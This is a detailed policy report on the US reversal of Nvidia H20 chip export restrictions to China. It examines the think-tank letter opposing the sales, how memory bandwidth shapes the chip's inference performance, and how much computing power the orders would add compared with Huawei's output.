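# The think-tank case that Nvidia H20 sales add computing power to Chinese AI

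## The H20 decision and the letter asking Lutnick to reverse it

The H20 is an AI chip that the American company Nvidia designed for sale in China. In April 2025 the US government stopped those sales on national-security grounds. Three months later it told Nvidia that sales could resume, and a dispute began over how much the chip would help Chinese AI developers.

Much of the case against selling came from policy researchers in Washington. In April, the Institute for Progress (IFP), an innovation policy think tank, had called for a halt to H20 sales in a report by Tim Fist, Tao Burga and Arushi Gupta. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) both work on defence and foreign policy. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studies technology and security, and its analysts Hanna Dohmen and Jacob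 Feldgoise wrote a standard guide to the chip rules. Gregory Allen, then director of the Wadhwani AI Center at CSIS, was the best-known voice there. CSIS takes no policy positions, and Allen stressed that his views were his own in *DeepSeek*, his testimony to a House subcommittee that April. In August he argued that "all the best Chinese AI companies say: buying H20s would help", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Export Controls Have Helped Nvidia Stay Ahead of Chinese, Researcher Says* (2025).

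### What the rules measured

An AI chip is a processor that does many simple calculations at once. Developers use these chips to train models and to run them. In training, the chips process large amounts of data and adjust the model's parameters, the stored numbers that determine its output. Running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question, is called inference. Both training and inference depend on how fast a chip calculates and on its memory bandwidth, the amount of data it can move between its memory and its processors each second. If the memory is too slow, a fast processor spends part of its time waiting for data.

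An export licence is government permission to ship a particular product to a particular destination. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, sets technical limits for AI chips. Companies can ship chips below those limits without a licence but must apply for one to ship chips above them. CSET explained that under the October 2023 rules, BIS would refuse most applications for China.

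The first limits, from October 2022, left a gap because BIS controlled a chip only if it passed both a processing performance score of 4,800 and a rate of 600 gigabytes per second for transferring data to other chips, according to *Wafer Wars*, by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. Nvidia cut the data transfer rate of its A100 and H100 chips to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

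In October 2023 BIS stopped testing how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips and built the test on two other figures, neither of which measures memory bandwidth. Total processing performance (TPP) is the trillions of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles, using whichever length gives the highest result. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the processor in square millimetres. A data-centre chip needs an ordinary licence if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. A quicker licensing procedure covers chips below those limits with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

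The H20 falls just under the limits. The Institute for Progress gives its speed on 16-bit numbers as 148 TFLOP/s (trillion operations per second), and 148 times 16 is 2,368, below the 2,400 limit. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Preps More Hopper AI GPUs for Chinese Market* gives its density as 2.9, compared with 19.4 for the H100, so it is also below the 3.2 limit. It also lists 96 gigabytes of memory running at up to 4.0 terabytes per second, which the rules did not restrict. In December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips use, as a separate component, but memory already packaged inside a chip like the H20 could still go to China.

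### From the April stop to the August deal

OPB's *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's H20 chip crackdown* (2025), an NPR story of 9 April 2025, reported that the White House had dropped its plans for curbs. But that same day the government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence for the H20, and on 14 April it said the requirement would last indefinitely. NVIDIA (2025) disclosed in its filing to investors that the requirement also covered any other chip matching the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth (the data rate between chips) or a combination of the two. Nellis and Freifeld's Reuters story, *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, reported that Nvidia expected charges of $5.5 billion. In May, Nvidia booked a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments.

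The stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, which a separate control covers. Even a chip that passes the performance test may not go into a Chinese system that reaches 200 PFLOP/s (thousand trillion operations per second) on 32-bit numbers within 41,600 cubic feet. The Institute for Progress had calculated that about 2,700 H20s, at 74 TFLOP/s each, would reach that limit. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly ordered $16 billion worth, so they would have had to spread the chips over some 500 separate clusters to stay legal. In a later letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), its Republican chair, Representative John Moolenaar, put the threshold at roughly 4,550 chips. His figure, which matches the H20's slower standard 32-bit speed of 44 TFLOP/s, is also a tiny fraction of the number ordered.

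Evidence that a Chinese company had already broken the rule was weaker. Tencent's published code mentions H20s in connection with its Hunyuan-Large model, and the Institute for Progress calculated that training the model would have taken four to nine months on fewer than 2,700 of them. But the instructions in that code cover only fine-tuning, the adjustment of an already trained model, and Tencent had not disclosed how long the training took. These facts made a breach a reasonable inference but did not prove one.

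Meanwhile, the chip had become part of a trade dispute. China had halted exports of rare earths, metals used in the magnets that American car and defence manufacturers need. Talks in Geneva in May and London in June produced a framework for restarting shipments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told senators in June, "There is no quid pro quo in terms of chips for rare earths", as quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *US Not Easing Chip Export Controls to Get China's Critical Minerals* (2025).

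Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump at the White House on 10 July. Four days later NVIDIA announced that it was applying to sell the H20 again and that the government had assured it of licences. Officials then explained the decision in several ways:

- Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied it to rare earths: "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets", The Japan Times quoted him as saying. Bessent now called the H20 controls "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London", according to Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025).
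- Lutnick also described the H20 as Nvidia's "fourth best" chip and said he wanted Chinese developers to stay on American technology, in remarks that Quartz reported.
- David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, called it a "deprecated chip" and wanted Nvidia to take market share from Huawei, China's leading AI chip maker, as Lowe (2025), in *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*, noted.
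- Bessent added that Huawei already had an equivalent chip.

These explanations are hard to reconcile, because Beijing would have had little reason to release magnets in exchange for the H20 if Huawei could already supply an equivalent in the quantities Chinese companies wanted.

In August BIS approved the sales. On 11 August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its American rival AMD, which sells a comparable chip called the MI308, would pay the US government 15% of their revenue from these chips in China. The Congressional Research Service pointed to two possible legal obstacles. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and a statute forbids BIS from charging fees for export licences.

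### The letter and its signatories

On 28 July, between the announcement and the revenue deal, twenty people wrote to Lutnick asking him to reverse the decision. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that lobbies on AI policy, organised the letter, and its president, Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, signed first. Several other signatories had held security posts, including Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency. Much of the rest were think-tank staff. Fist signed for IFP and Liza Tobin, formerly of the National Security Council, signed for CNAS, alongside people from the Hudson Institute, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies and the Foundation for American Innovation. Kyle Bass, an investor, also signed. Nobody signed for CSIS or CSET, though the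 letter's footnotes cite a 2022 paper by Allen as well as IFP's April report.

The signatories were an unusual political mix. Oren Cass, founder of the conservative think tank American Compass, compared the sale to earlier technology transfers by American companies that hoped for a lasting place in China. "They were duped", he said in a statement that MacKenzie published for the organisers in *National Security Leaders Urge Commerce to Restrict H20s*.

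The letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) argues that the H20 outperforms even the banned H100 at inference, that every H20 made for China uses up manufacturing capacity that American buyers need, that China's military will benefit, and that the reversal weakens export controls in general. The first two claims concern computing power. Members of Congress sent Lutnick similar objections within the same fortnight. Moolenaar wrote on 18 July, the House Democrats Raja Krishnamoorthi and Gregory Meeks on 27 July, five senior Senate Democrats on 28 July and Senator Elissa Slotkin on 29 July.

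### Would the Chinese military use the chips?

The signatories described the main H20 customers as "nominally civilian" companies and said they expected China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), to use both the chips and the AI models that depend on them. They did not allege that the PLA was buying H20s.

The letter's signatories gave two grounds. One is Military-Civil Fusion, the Chinese government's strategy of turning commercial technology to military use, for which they cited Allen's paper. The other is that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to do so. The letter attributes this to the State Department, but its footnote cites a Reuters story based on a US official's statements. The official's assertion is about DeepSeek's conduct, not H20s, and the letter names no military system that runs on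 the chip.

Still, the worry about military use is the reason the controls exist. When BIS tightened them in 2023, it listed the uses it feared, including automatic target recognition, missile guidance and cyber attacks. Slotkin (2025) went much further, likening the sale to President Truman handing nuclear material to the Soviet Union and writing that it "amounts to equipping" the PLA with attack drones and missile targeting systems. She offered no evidence of how chips in a cloud company's data centre would contribute to those weapons.

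Before the reversal became public, Huang had answered the military argument by telling CNN that the PLA would avoid American chips because Washington could cut them off. "They simply can't rely on it", he said in the interview, which was covered in Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia’s Huang Says China’s Military Unlikely to Use US AI Chips* (2025). After the letter, an Nvidia spokesperson said that the H20 "will not enhance anyone's military capabilities" and that the administration had "full visibility and authority over every H20 transaction", according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers, former officials press Commerce over NVIDIA’s chip sales to China*.

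Huang's point has some force against the idea of a PLA data centre full of H20s. It is much weaker against the other half of the claim, because a civilian company could develop a model on H20s and the military could then run it on Chinese hardware, without relying on an American supplier. The promise of visibility is also limited, since knowing who bought a chip does not reveal what the buyer later does with it. The Institute for Progress had complained in April that the US had no effective oversight of chips after export, and the Congressional Research Service notes that BIS has had trouble inspecting licensed users in China.

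The signatories' argument also has a weakness, because it doesn't distinguish the H20 from other processors. If China doesn't separate civilian from military computing, then every useful processor sold there helps the PLA, and so does every one that Huawei makes. Military-Civil Fusion is a reason to think some of the benefit would reach the military, but the size of the benefit depends on how much computing power the H20 adds to what China can get elsewhere. Moolenaar asked Commerce to make that comparison.

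### Does the reversal weaken export controls generally?

The letter supports this claim only with predictions and gives no footnotes for it. The signatories thought allies and rivals might see the reversal as a loss of resolve, that China might ask for more, and that some of the 24 other countries needing licences for such chips might try the same.

Krishnamoorthi and Meeks made the argument better, because they used the administration's own words. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had testified on 12 June that controls rest on "an assessment of what would promote national security and foreign policy interests" (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2025). A month later, Bessent called the H20 control a negotiating chip. They reasoned that either the H20 was dangerous and the government was now letting China have it, or it had never been dangerous and the government had restricted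 a major American company to gain leverage in tariff talks. Officials may instead have changed their minds about the risk, but the administration had published no new assessment to support that explanation.

Credibility matters because American controls on equipment for making advanced chips work only if Japan and the Netherlands, which also export such equipment, keep similar rules. A government that trades away its own restrictions will find it harder to ask others to bear the cost of theirs. Neither the signatories nor the two Democrats named a country that had relaxed its controls, though there had been little time for any to do so in the two weeks since the announcement.

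In Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule*, White House spokesman Kush Desai replied that American leadership in AI and keeping the most advanced technology from adversaries "are not mutually exclusive". Nvidia called the criticism "misguided". Neither reply addresses the critics' objection to the bargaining.

The August revenue deal strengthened the signatories' case. *U.S.-China chip war* (Gordon, 2025) reports that Bessent called the deal a "model" that the government might extend to other industries, while the political scientist Jennifer Lind described it as "ruinous for a functioning export control regime". Trump said he might also allow a weakened version of Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation of chips. China was reportedly pressing Washington to relax the controls on high-bandwidth memory, much as the signatories had predicted. Other analysts who spoke to Gordon saw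 the deal as a one-off, and the historian Chris Miller expected the backlash to discourage further loosening.

Miller's expectation did not hold. By early 2026 BIS had moved from a policy of denial to case-by-case review for a class of stronger chips, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes. This change fits the signatories' forecast, but it is weak evidence that the H20 decision caused it, because an administration that preferred selling chips to withholding them might have made both choices anyway.

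## Why memory bandwidth makes the H20 strong at inference

The H20 has about 19% more memory bandwidth than the H100 but only about 15% of its processing speed. Generating text often depends more on bandwidth than on processing speed. Whether the H20 outperforms the H100 at inference, as the letter claims, depends on the model, the length of the text and the number of requests a chip serves at the same time.

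### How a language model writes

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model answers a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it processes the whole prompt in parallel. The chip reads the model's parameters (its weights) from memory and applies them to many tokens at once, so it does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it reads. The chip's processing speed therefore limits how fast prefill runs.

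In the second stage, called decoding, the model generates its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the chip has to read the weights again, along with the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for every earlier token. With a single request, the chip does only about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, so its processors spend most of their time waiting for data from memory.

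Operators reduce this waste by serving several requests at once, so that each reading of the weights yields a token for every request in the batch. Larger batches require more arithmetic but no more reading of weights, so at some point processing speed becomes the limit in decoding too. Batching doesn't reduce the reading of stored context, because each request has its own.

*Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026) divides a chip's processing speed by its memory bandwidth to find how many operations the chip can do in the time it takes to read one byte. For 8-bit numbers, this is 74 on the H20 and about 590 on the H100. If a task needs fewer operations per byte than this, memory bandwidth limits the chip's speed; if it needs more, processing speed does. Memory bandwidth therefore limits both chips on tasks that need fewer than 74 operations per byte, and the H20 should be faster on these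 because it has more bandwidth.

| | H20 | H100 | H20 as a share of H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory capacity | 96 GB | 80 GB | 120% |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 119% |
| Processing speed, 16-bit | 148 TFLOP/s | 989 TFLOP/s | 15% |
| Processing speed, 8-bit | 296 TFLOP/s | 1,979 TFLOP/s | 15% |

Liu gives the memory and 8-bit figures for both chips. The 16-bit figures come from *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which compares the H20 with the H800. Liu lists the H800 with the same 8-bit speed and memory as the H100. Nvidia also made an upgraded H20 with 141 GB of memory and 4.8 TB/s of bandwidth.

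### A worked example

The calculation below is original to this report and assumes a model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in one byte. It ignores stored context for now. The weights take up 70 GB, so the model fits in either chip's memory.

When a chip handles one request at a time, its maximum speed in tokens per second is its memory bandwidth divided by the size of the model's weights, a formula that *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) also uses. For a model with 70 GB of weights, the limit is about 57 tokens a second on the H20 (4,000 GB/s ÷ 70 GB) and about 48 on the H100 (3,350 GB/s ÷ 70 GB). The H20's limit is 19% higher, in proportion to its bandwidth.

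Each token takes about 140 billion operations (two for each parameter). At 296 trillion operations a second, the H20 can produce at most about 2,110 tokens a second across all requests. It reaches that limit at a batch size of about 37. The H100's limit is about 14,100 tokens a second, reached at a batch size of about 295.

| Batch size | H20, total tokens per second | H100, total tokens per second |
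|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 48 |
| 37 | 2,110 | 1,770 |
| 44 | 2,110 | 2,110 |
| 100 | 2,110 | 4,790 |
| 295 | 2,110 | 14,100 |

The H100 overtakes at a batch size of about 44 and ends up nearly seven times as fast.

The H20 also processes prompts more slowly than the H100, so it takes longer to answer when the prompt is long and the reply is short. A prompt of 4,096 tokens would take the H20 at least 1.9 seconds to process, compared with 0.3 seconds on the H100. With a single request, the H20 then generates each token about 3.4 milliseconds faster, so it finishes first only if the answer is longer than about 485 tokens.

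All of these speeds are upper limits. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) tested models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on one request at a time. The H100 reached only 27% of its peak memory bandwidth, while the L4, a much slower Nvidia chip, reached 81%. Liu attributes such shortfalls to the delay in launching each piece of work on the chip. Faster memory doesn't shorten that delay, so the H20's real lead on small models could be well under 19%.

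### Long contexts help the H20, but DeepSeek's design does not

*Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025), a paper by the Chinese AI developer StepFun, calculates that Alibaba's Qwen3-32B model reads about 1.07 GB of stored context for every token it generates when the context is 8,000 tokens long, and 4.29 GB at 32,000 tokens.

When the worked example includes Qwen3-32B's stored context and the arithmetic that goes with it, the H100 overtakes the H20 at a batch size of about 99 instead of 44 for a context of 8,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, the H100 never overtakes the H20, because memory bandwidth limits both chips at every batch size.

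The H20's larger memory also helps. After loading 70 GB of weights, the H20 has 26 GB left, enough for 24 of the 8,000-token contexts, while the H100 has 10 GB left, enough for nine. Operators usually spread a large model over several chips, which reduces this difference.

DeepSeek's models, by contrast, compress the stored context, so DeepSeek-V3 reads only about 0.29 GB per token at 8,000 tokens, but they do much more arithmetic on what they read. StepFun puts this at 512 operations per byte, compared with 32 for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. The H20 can perform only 74 operations in the time it takes to read a byte, so its slow processors limit how fast it can process DeepSeek-V3's stored context at any batch size.

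StepFun turned these figures into theoretical costs for attention, the part of a model that uses the stored context. Per million tokens at a context of 8,000:

| | On an H20 | On an H800 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | $0.128 | $0.054 |
| Qwen3-235B | $0.054 | $0.135 |

The H20's advantage on Qwen3 comes entirely from price, since StepFun assumed that an H20 rents for $0.80 an hour and an H800 for $2. The two chips take the same amount of time on Qwen3, while DeepSeek-V3's attention takes nearly six times as long on the H20 as on the H800.

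DeepSeek's models also suit the H20 because they use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only 37 billion of the 671 billion parameters. Different requests need different experts, so a batch makes the chip read most of the weights but do relatively little arithmetic with them. Liu calculates that without this effect, arithmetic would become the limit for a group of 16 H20s at a batch size of about 37. The design raises that threshold to about 670, or to about 225 after counting attention at 8,000 tokens.

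### Where "20% faster" came from

The figure dates from November 2023, when Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) wrote for SemiAnalysis, in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, that one of Nvidia's new chips for China was "over 20% faster than the H100" at inference with large language models. Nvidia had product samples but had not begun mass production, so the figure probably came from the chip's specifications rather than from chips in service. It is close to the 19% lead in bandwidth.

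In April 2025 the Institute for Progress, citing the SemiAnalysis article, wrote that the H20 was 20% faster than the H100 "for inference tasks", but added that the H100 is much better for training. The July letter cites the institute's report and repeats the claim about inference.

The institute did not specify the batch size, prompt length or type of model behind its figure. In the worked example, the H20 leads by about 20% when each chip is generating text for a few dozen requests or fewer, or when contexts are very long. The lead disappears in prefill and in large batches with short contexts. It is least likely to hold for DeepSeek's models. That is a problem for the argument, because a Reuters story that the institute cites linked the jump in H20 orders to Chinese companies adopting those models.

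### Measurements on real servers

Zhang and colleagues work with Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company that runs H20s on a very large scale. In September 2025 they reported serving DeepSeek-R1 with 4,096-token prompts. Each server of eight H20s processed 16,500 prompt tokens a second, or generated 5,700 tokens a second when used for decoding.

LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports the closest published H100 test, using DeepSeek-V3, which has the same design as R1. With prompts about as long as those in the H20 test, each server of eight H100s processed 50,302 prompt tokens per second or generated 17,373 output tokens per second. The H100 was about three times as fast as the H20 in both stages.

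The two tests were set up differently. The H100 team spread decoding over 72 chips, while Ant Group used 16 H20s. The H100 team also only simulated predicting several tokens at once, which Ant Group actually did. The H100's lead in prefill should have been closer to sevenfold, so the H100 team probably left much of its chips' processing speed unused. Even without these differences, the H20 would be unlikely to lead by 20%.

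Ant Group's other results show the effect of limited processing speed. Raising the batch size by 50%, from 32 to 48 requests per chip, increased output per chip by only 6%, from 675 to 714 tokens a second. At 48 requests per chip, 16 chips handle 768 requests at once, which is past the point where Liu expects processing speed to become the limit.

The H20 is still a reasonable chip for inference. Its output is a third of the H100's, about twice what its processing speed, which the export rules measure, would suggest. At StepFun's rental prices, and assuming an H100 rents for the same price as an H800, a token from an H20 would cost about a fifth more than one from an H100.

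Bandwidth matters much more when the chips handle a single request, as expected from the worked example. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) describes running a model with 1.6 trillion parameters on eight of the upgraded H20s. The H20s generated up to 271 tokens a second, compared with a reported 383.7 on the B300, one of Nvidia's much newer Blackwell chips. The B300 was 1.42 times as fast, with 1.67 times the bandwidth and about 46 times the peak processing speed (counting 4-bit numbers for the B300 and 8-bit numbers for the H20). The engineers had tuned their software heavily for the H20. For regular service they recommended a slower set-up, at 150 to 174 tokens a second, because the fastest one had room for only a single request at the longest contexts.

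Chinese engineers have also altered models to suit the chip. Meng and Pan (2026), in *GQLA*, converted a version of DeepSeek-V3.1 so that it could do less arithmetic on its stored context. On eight upgraded H20s, this raised output by 22% to 35% at the same batch sizes. The converted model scored almost the same on average across eight tests (77.79% compared with 77.84%), but became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. H20 owners can therefore partly overcome the handicap of DeepSeek's design, with some loss of quality.

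### Why inference matters to capability

The October 2023 rules came at a time when inference mostly meant serving a finished model to users. The Institute for Progress argued that it had since become part of how developers make models more capable, in three ways:

- Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, write out long chains of working before they answer. They can use more computing power to reach better answers.
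- Developers use existing models to write synthetic data, which they then use to train new ones.
- In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and the developer adjusts its parameters according to how well each attempt scores. Producing the attempts is inference.

StepFun gives two of these reasons for designing its own model around cheap decoding. It writes that reasoning models become more intelligent by thinking longer, so cheaper decoding allows more intelligence on a fixed budget, and that faster decoding speeds up reinforcement learning. StepFun's account is useful support because it was explaining an engineering choice, not arguing about export controls.

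The argument is strongest for reasoning models, because the H20 is well suited to generating their long answers. It is less clear for synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Nobody is waiting for synthetic data, so a developer can produce it in very large batches, where the H100 does best unless contexts are long. Reinforcement learning also includes adjusting the model's parameters, which is training work and depends on the processing speed that the H20 lacks.

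Allen had made a similar case in March 2025, in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. He called the H20 "inference specialized" and based his argument on demand for inference, without comparing the chip's bandwidth with the H100's. He cited a Barclays forecast that inference would make up 70% of demand for AI computing by 2026. Huang had estimated in February 2024 that inference made up 40% of customers' use of Nvidia chips, up from about 10% in 2016. The Institute for Progress cites another forecast that inference would use 4.5 times as much computing as training by 2026, or about 82% of the total.

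Allen also suggested how the H20 could contribute to a leading Chinese model without being good at training. DeepSeek might train the model in a data centre that combined H800s and H100s already in China, and run inference on a much larger cluster of Huawei chips or H20s. He called this a "plausible, perhaps even likely" path. DeepSeek had stopped accepting new users after its sudden success in early 2025. The company blamed cyberattacks, but Allen thought it had probably run short of computing power.

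The H20 was still widely used for inference in August 2026, according to LMSYS's account of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The engineers used the 141 GB version for decoding and the 96 GB version for prefill, the stage the H20 suits least. Prefill for a prompt of about a million tokens took 43.7 seconds on 32 chips. Owners with enough H20s could evidently make up for the slow processors by using more of them.

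### Proposals to control inference chips

If bandwidth makes a chip valuable, limits based only on processing speed won't account for that value. The Institute for Progress proposed two ways for BIS to address this.

One option was to restrict any data-centre AI chip packaged with high-bandwidth memory that BIS already controls as a separate component. This would keep the rules simple because BIS could reuse its existing definitions and thresholds. The other was to add memory bandwidth to the chip limits, alongside total processing performance and performance density. The institute thought this more flexible because BIS could adjust the threshold as technology developed. It would also cover chips that reached high bandwidth with another kind of memory, an advantage given that Nvidia had already redesigned its chips twice to fit the limits in force.

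The licence requirement of April 2025 already worked somewhat like the second proposal, because it covered other chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth. In January 2026 BIS added a bandwidth limit to its published rules, but used it to define which chips are eligible for the easier case-by-case review (Federal Register, 2026). Eligible chips must have a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The rule lists the H200, which has a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s, as one chip that qualifies.

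## How much computing power the sales would add

In a later dispute over exports, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that the number of AI chips China acquires matters much more than which types it may buy. The largest AI models take tens or hundreds of thousands of chips to train, and developers need more to serve customers and test new methods. OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for research, not for training or running the models it released.

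### The order behind the estimate

The Institute for Progress began with a report in The Information, a technology news site, that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s. At an average price of roughly $12,000, that comes to 1.33 million chips. The institute thought about 1 million were already in China, so the orders would more than double the stock.

All three inputs are press reports or outside estimates. The institute later put the price at $10,000 to $13,000, at which $16 billion would buy 1.2 to 1.6 million chips. If the $16 billion included complete servers, at about $150,000 for eight chips, the total would be only about 850,000. The figure for existing stock is SemiAnalysis's estimate of how many H20s Nvidia produced in 2024, not how many Chinese companies had installed. The institute also cites SemiAnalysis on DeepSeek's chips, saying that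 most were H800s and H20s but not giving a number for either.

Nvidia seems to have filled only part of the order before sales stopped in April. The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimates from Nvidia's revenue that the company produced about 460,000 H20s in 2025, roughly a third of the number ordered.

### Comparing the order with Colossus

The Institute for Progress called the order "over six times the size of Colossus", the data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, of Elon Musk's company xAI. Colossus then held 200,000 chips and was the largest data centre in the world. The comparison is based on the number of chips, and the institute acknowledges in a footnote that Colossus uses H100s instead of H20s.

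Restating the order as H100s gives two very different answers. These are original calculations from the chips' specifications:

| Measure | One H20 as a share of an H100 | 1.33 million H20s, in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Processing speed, 16-bit | 15% | about 200,000 |
| Memory bandwidth | 119% | about 1.6 million |

The order roughly matches xAI's Colossus in processing speed and has about seven times its memory bandwidth. The bandwidth comparison accounts for the faster memory of the H200s, which made up 50,000 of Colossus's 200,000 chips. The institute's figure of "over six times" is therefore close to right for bandwidth, though the institute got it by counting chips.

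The lower figure is the better guide for training and processing prompts, and the higher one for generating text with few requests or very long contexts. Much real work falls between the two. In the published server tests of DeepSeek's models, an H20 was about a third as fast as an H100. At that rate, the order would provide as much computing power as about 440,000 H100s.

### The supercomputer calculation

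The Institute for Progress also argued from the size of the order that the sales were probably illegal. It calculated that about 2,700 H20s make a supercomputer, so the buyers would have needed at least 494 separate clusters to stay within the rule. American companies rarely build many small clusters when they could build a large one, because closely connected chips work more efficiently.

That count uses the H20's speed in TF32 (74 TFLOP/s), an Nvidia format that stores numbers in 32 bits but uses fewer in calculations. The rule refers to "single-precision (32-bit)" performance, which fits the chip's standard 32-bit speed (44 TFLOP/s) at least as well. Using the slower speed gives Representative Moolenaar's limit of about 4,550 chips and reduces the number of clusters to 294, which is still far more than anyone would choose to build.

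The limit applies only to chips within 41,600 cubic feet. The institute estimated that 2,703 H20s would take up about 15,300 cubic feet, including aisles. A company could arguably comply in one large building by giving each chip about 2.7 times as much room, or 1.6 times at the slower speed. This would waste space and require longer cables, but it would be easier than running hundreds of separate sites.

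The choice of speed matters more for the inference that Tencent had already broken the rule. The institute estimated that Hunyuan-Large would take four to nine months to train, assuming a reported 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations and chips running at 90% to 40% of their peak speed. DeepSeek had trained a model of similar size in under two months, so the institute thought Tencent had probably used a larger cluster.

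With 4,550 chips, the same training takes 67 to 151 days. Both figures appear in a footnote to the institute's report, apparently left over from a calculation at the slower speed. At 40% of peak speed, Tencent could therefore have stayed within the limit and finished in about five months. That is slow compared with DeepSeek but not implausible, so the evidence of a breach is weaker than the institute suggested.

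Shortly afterwards, the government restricted the H20 on supercomputer grounds. The institute then added a note to its report saying that officials had found that the exports violated the rule, as the institute had concluded earlier. In explaining the restriction to investors, Nvidia mentioned only a risk that the chips would be used in supercomputers.

### What China could make itself

Huawei's best chip in 2025 was the Ascend 910C. The Institute for Progress wrote that the 910C reportedly had about 60% of the H100's inference performance, and that the H20 was "far more powerful at inference" than anything non-American companies sold in China. The specifications only partly support this. The H20 has 25% more memory bandwidth than the 910C, but the 910C calculates about five times as fast. By these specifications, the 910C should be better at processing prompts and large batches, although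 Huawei's less mature software reduces the performance users get.

The stronger argument was about how many chips Huawei could make. Each 910C needs two dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. Huawei had used shell companies to obtain more than two million dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes most of the world's advanced chips. It had also stockpiled over a year's supply of high-bandwidth memory. The institute thought this was enough for around one million 910Cs, after which Huawei would depend on Chinese factories that could not yet make such parts at scale. In *Global Compute and National Security*, a CNAS report published the month the government reversed its decision, Egan (2025) likewise judged that Chinese chip production lagged considerably behind what frontier AI development requires.

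Later estimates of Huawei's chip output can be compared with the H20 order. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) gathered five outside estimates of Huawei's 2025 output and converted them to B300s, Nvidia's best chip at the time. The estimates ranged from 40,000 to 146,000 B300s. A B300 has about 3.8 times the total processing performance of an H100. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimated in 2026 that Huawei had made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and would make 1.5 million in 2026.

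| | Processing speed, in H100s | Memory bandwidth, in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| H20 order of April 2025 | 200,000 | 1.6 million |
| Huawei's output in 2025, from the five estimates | 150,000 to 550,000 | 190,000 to 700,000 |
| Huawei's output in 2026, from Epoch AI | 880,000 | 1.15 million |

The bandwidth figures for Huawei are original calculations. The 2025 row counts every Huawei chip as a 910C, and the 2026 row uses Epoch AI's breakdown by model. In processing speed, the order equals between a third of Huawei's 2025 output and slightly more than all of it. In bandwidth, the order is at least twice Huawei's 2025 output and more than Epoch AI expected Huawei to make in 2026.

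High-bandwidth memory is also the main bottleneck in Huawei's chip production, according to Epoch AI, which expected Huawei's foreign stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million Huawei chips forecast for that year would use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, and half would use a slower kind. Chinese companies had stockpiled roughly 13 million stacks of 16 GB each before the December 2024 controls. At 96 GB per chip, the H20s on order would have contained about 60% as much memory as that stockpile. Huawei could not have removed this memory for use in its own chips, but its customers could have used it by running the H20s.

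Treasury Secretary Bessent's claim that Huawei already had an equivalent chip is therefore fair as a comparison of single chips, but much weaker for the quantities Chinese companies wanted to buy.

### Do chips for China come out of American supply?

The July letter also claimed that every H20 made for China uses manufacturing capacity that American buyers need. The Institute for Progress had argued in April that Nvidia could sell every chip it made, so the same capacity could produce H100s or newer B200s for American companies and their allies. It cited Huang's 2024 remarks about limited supply and Oracle founder Larry Ellison's description that year of a dinner with Huang as "begging for GPUs". It also noted that four large American cloud companies planned to spend $320 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025.

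A more careful test came a year later, for the H200, in the Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). It holds that new production for China displaces American chips if three conditions are met:

- Both kinds of chip need the same input, such as memory or factory time.
- That input is scarce.
- American customers would otherwise get it.

The institute found strong evidence that newly made H200s met all three in 2026. For the 700,000 H200s Nvidia already had in stock, it found only weak evidence of any loss to American buyers. Worldwide sales of new H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025.

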